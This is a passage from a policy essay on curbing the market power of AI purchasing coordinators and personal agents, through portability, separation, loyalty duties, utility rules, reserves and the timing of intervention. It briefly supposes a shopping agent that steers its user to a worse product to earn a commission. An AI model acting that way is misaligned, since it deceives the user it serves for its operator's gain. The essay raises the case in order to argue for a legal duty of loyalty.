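Lawmakers could also weaken some sources of a coordinator's power by making the coordinator easier to leave. Data portability lets people move their records to a competitor, and interoperability lets competing systems work together.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose in *Protocols and Power* that large platforms should have to let authorised AI applications read a user's data and act on the user's behalf, for instance by sending emails or updating customer records. A new agent could then do its job from the first day. Suppliers could benefit from similar rights, because a new coordinator cannot see a workshop's ten years of punctual deliveries if only the old coordinator has the records.

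Toll-free numbers in the United States offer an encouraging precedent. Until 1993, a business that changed phone companies lost its toll-free number, which might be printed on all its advertising. Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T and MCI reduced their margins on toll-free contracts once customers could keep their numbers.

A purchasing history is much more complex than a phone number. Records of a workshop's defects might reveal a carmaker's unreleased designs, and an agent with permission to act could do a lot of damage if someone hacked it. Portability can also help the strongest company, since customers might use it to move their data from small coordinators to the biggest one. To address this problem for data from connected devices, the EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, bars DMA gatekeepers from receiving such data at a user's request.

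### Separating the party that sets the rules from those who bid

A coordinator that also sells seats has a reason to write specifications that suit its own factory. A law could make it choose between coordinating and selling seats.

American lawmakers tried this kind of separation with railways, many of which owned coal mines and also carried coal for competing mines. In 1906 Congress prohibited railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court interpreted the ban narrowly, so a railway could still carry coal from a separate mining company whose shares it owned, and much of the conflict of interest remained.

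The 1984 break-up of AT&T went further by separating the local telephone networks from the long-distance business, so the local companies no longer had a reason to favour AT&T's calls. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent to about half by the mid-1990s. Local service remained a monopoly in most places because the break-up did not create competing local networks.

Separation can also destroy something customers value, as the research on Amazon's own brands showed. A less drastic rule would let a company stay in both businesses but require it to treat everyone equally. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, recommends this for companies that supply AI models to other developers while selling applications of their own. It models the duty on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over the rest. But equal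 treatment is harder to check than separate ownership, which is why estimates of Amazon's self-preferencing differ so widely.

Neither rule would affect the seat coordinator, which owns no factories. They also wouldn't stop an independent grader from preferring bids written by AI.

### A duty of loyalty for agents

Lawyers and some financial advisers must put their clients' interests before their own. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly think tank, Sally Hubbard argues that AI agents should have to either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company.

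A duty of loyalty would address the power an agent has because its user can't see what it left out. For example, a shopping agent might earn a $10 commission on one kettle and nothing on a better one at the same price. The duty would prohibit the agent from recommending the worse kettle to earn the commission.

Some evidence suggests that such duties work. In 2016 the US Department of Labor introduced a rule that would have required brokers to put retirement savers first. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, a retirement product that often pays brokers large commissions, and found that sales of the most expensive ones fell by 52 percent after the department proposed the rule. A court struck the rule down in 2018.

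Proving that an AI agent was disloyal may be harder than spotting an expensive annuity. A court would have to compare the recommendation with all the alternatives the agent could have found, which might require rerunning the search.

Loyalty to the user also does not protect suppliers and could make their position worse. A purchasing system perfectly loyal to its carmaker would look for the lowest price each workshop could bear. The seat coordinator may already be serving its customers as the law would require.

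### Utility rules, public options and cooperatives

If one company can serve a market more cheaply than two, a government may prefer to regulate that company instead of breaking it up. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman want to adapt the American law of networks and utilities to AI. Regulators could require companies to serve all customers on equal terms, and could set prices. Governments could also offer public alternatives for some parts of the AI supply chain, and users could own some of the companies as cooperatives.

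Price regulation has a mixed record. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland found that early state regulation had made no clear difference to American electricity prices. The same year, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that regulation can also encourage waste. If a regulator allows a utility to earn 8 percent on its capital, and the utility can raise money at 6 percent, every unnecessary $100 million power station adds $2 million a year to its profits. An AI company regulated this way could likewise profit from building data centres it doesn't need.

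A coordinator would be harder to regulate than a power company. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever sells it, but the seat coordinator's regulator would have to judge whether the coordinator chose the right workshop and paid that workshop enough. To do that well, the regulator would need much of the coordinator's data and expertise.

Cooperatives avoid part of this problem because the users supervise the company themselves. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, since private companies saw little profit in long rural lines. Farmers formed cooperatives with government loans, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten were connected. But a cooperative serves its owners, so one owned by the carmakers would have the same reason as the seat coordinator to underpay the workshops, and one owned by the workshops might overcharge the carmakers.

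A public coordinator could in principle balance both interests. But Albania's experience suggests that a public body also needs outside supervision, since prosecutors there are investigating officials at the agency that developed Diella.

### Keeping a second coordinator in reserve

The most direct way to weaken a sole coordinator is to make sure another one could take over. Suppose a carmaker spends $1 billion a year on parts, routing 80 percent of its orders through its preferred system and the rest through a competitor's, whose choices cost 2 percent more. Using the second system for $200 million of orders adds $4 million a year. This is worthwhile if it stops the main system's owner from adding more than 0.5 percent to the cost of the other $800 million. The second system also gives the carmaker a benchmark for the main one.

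Pratt & Whitney had been the only engine supplier for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters, and its engines had serious reliability problems. In 1984 the Air Force split its orders between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, which gave it a second supplier and better warranties. But keeping a second supplier is expensive and easy to cut from a budget. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for the F-35 to save the nearly $3 billion it expected to spend finishing it.

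Carmakers might also underinvest in a reserve, because each would prefer that the others pay to keep the second system in business. A government could solve this by paying for part of the reserve or by requiring every large buyer to use at least two coordinators. The second coordinator would have to run on a different enough AI model, or it would probably reject many of the same workshops. A team of human buyers could also serve as the reserve, and would preserve the skill of choosing suppliers without AI.

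A reserve would give workshops a second way to reach the same carmakers. Unlike separation or a duty of loyalty, it would therefore limit the seat coordinator's power even if the coordinator had done nothing wrong.

### Whether to act now or wait

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) argues that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) summarises the case for acting early. All the major AI companies have released personal agents since mid-2026, and the established technology companies can connect theirs to products people already use. Colville counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. If users became locked in, the company that owns an agent could charge shops high commissions or favour those that paid for a recommendation.

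In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the legal scholars Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi argue that it is far easier to keep a market open than to reopen it. They report that many competition officials have admitted to them that their agencies missed or underestimated how a few companies come to dominate digital markets. By the time cases reach a verdict, a fine may not restore competition. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a delay gives AI companies time to gain political influence, which would weaken later rules.

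ICLE replies that early rules can also do lasting harm, because regulators have to guess how a new market will develop. It points to ChatGPT's shrinking share of chatbot traffic and to Meta AI's share, which was less than 1 percent in January 2026 even though Meta had built it into WhatsApp. Web traffic figures may miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, though. ICLE also cites Judge Amit Mehta, who declined to "hobble Google's competitiveness" by banning the company from favouring its Gemini assistant in Chrome when competitors promote their own AI in the same way.

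Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares early intervention to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people before they commit a crime. Barnett points out that Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable until the iPhone arrived. Partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies are also usually non-exclusive, so a developer can get the money and computing power it needs to enter the market from several companies.

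Some of Barnett's examples are weaker than they look. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, but Instagram rose from 52 to 62 percent in the same surveys, and Meta owns both. Google still leads in search after more than two decades. Stucke and Ezrachi's history has the opposite weakness. It concentrates on the few companies that stayed dominant, although by their own account 209 platforms failed over 20 years.

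Much of the disagreement over whether to adopt a rule now or wait is about probabilities. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 million a year, and after five years it would be clear whether the rule was needed. Waiting would save $50 million. If one company could entrench itself in the meantime and do $1 billion of damage, waiting is better only if the chance of that is below 5 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for AI agents.

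Some remedies are also easier to reverse than others if they prove to be mistakes. A government can repeal an unnecessary portability rule fairly easily, and a carmaker can stop using a second coordinator within a year, but a divided company is hard to put back together. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for portability and reserves than for break-ups. ICLE's evidence of rapid change is a good reason to delay a break-up, but it doesn't show that letting customers take their records with them would do much harm.
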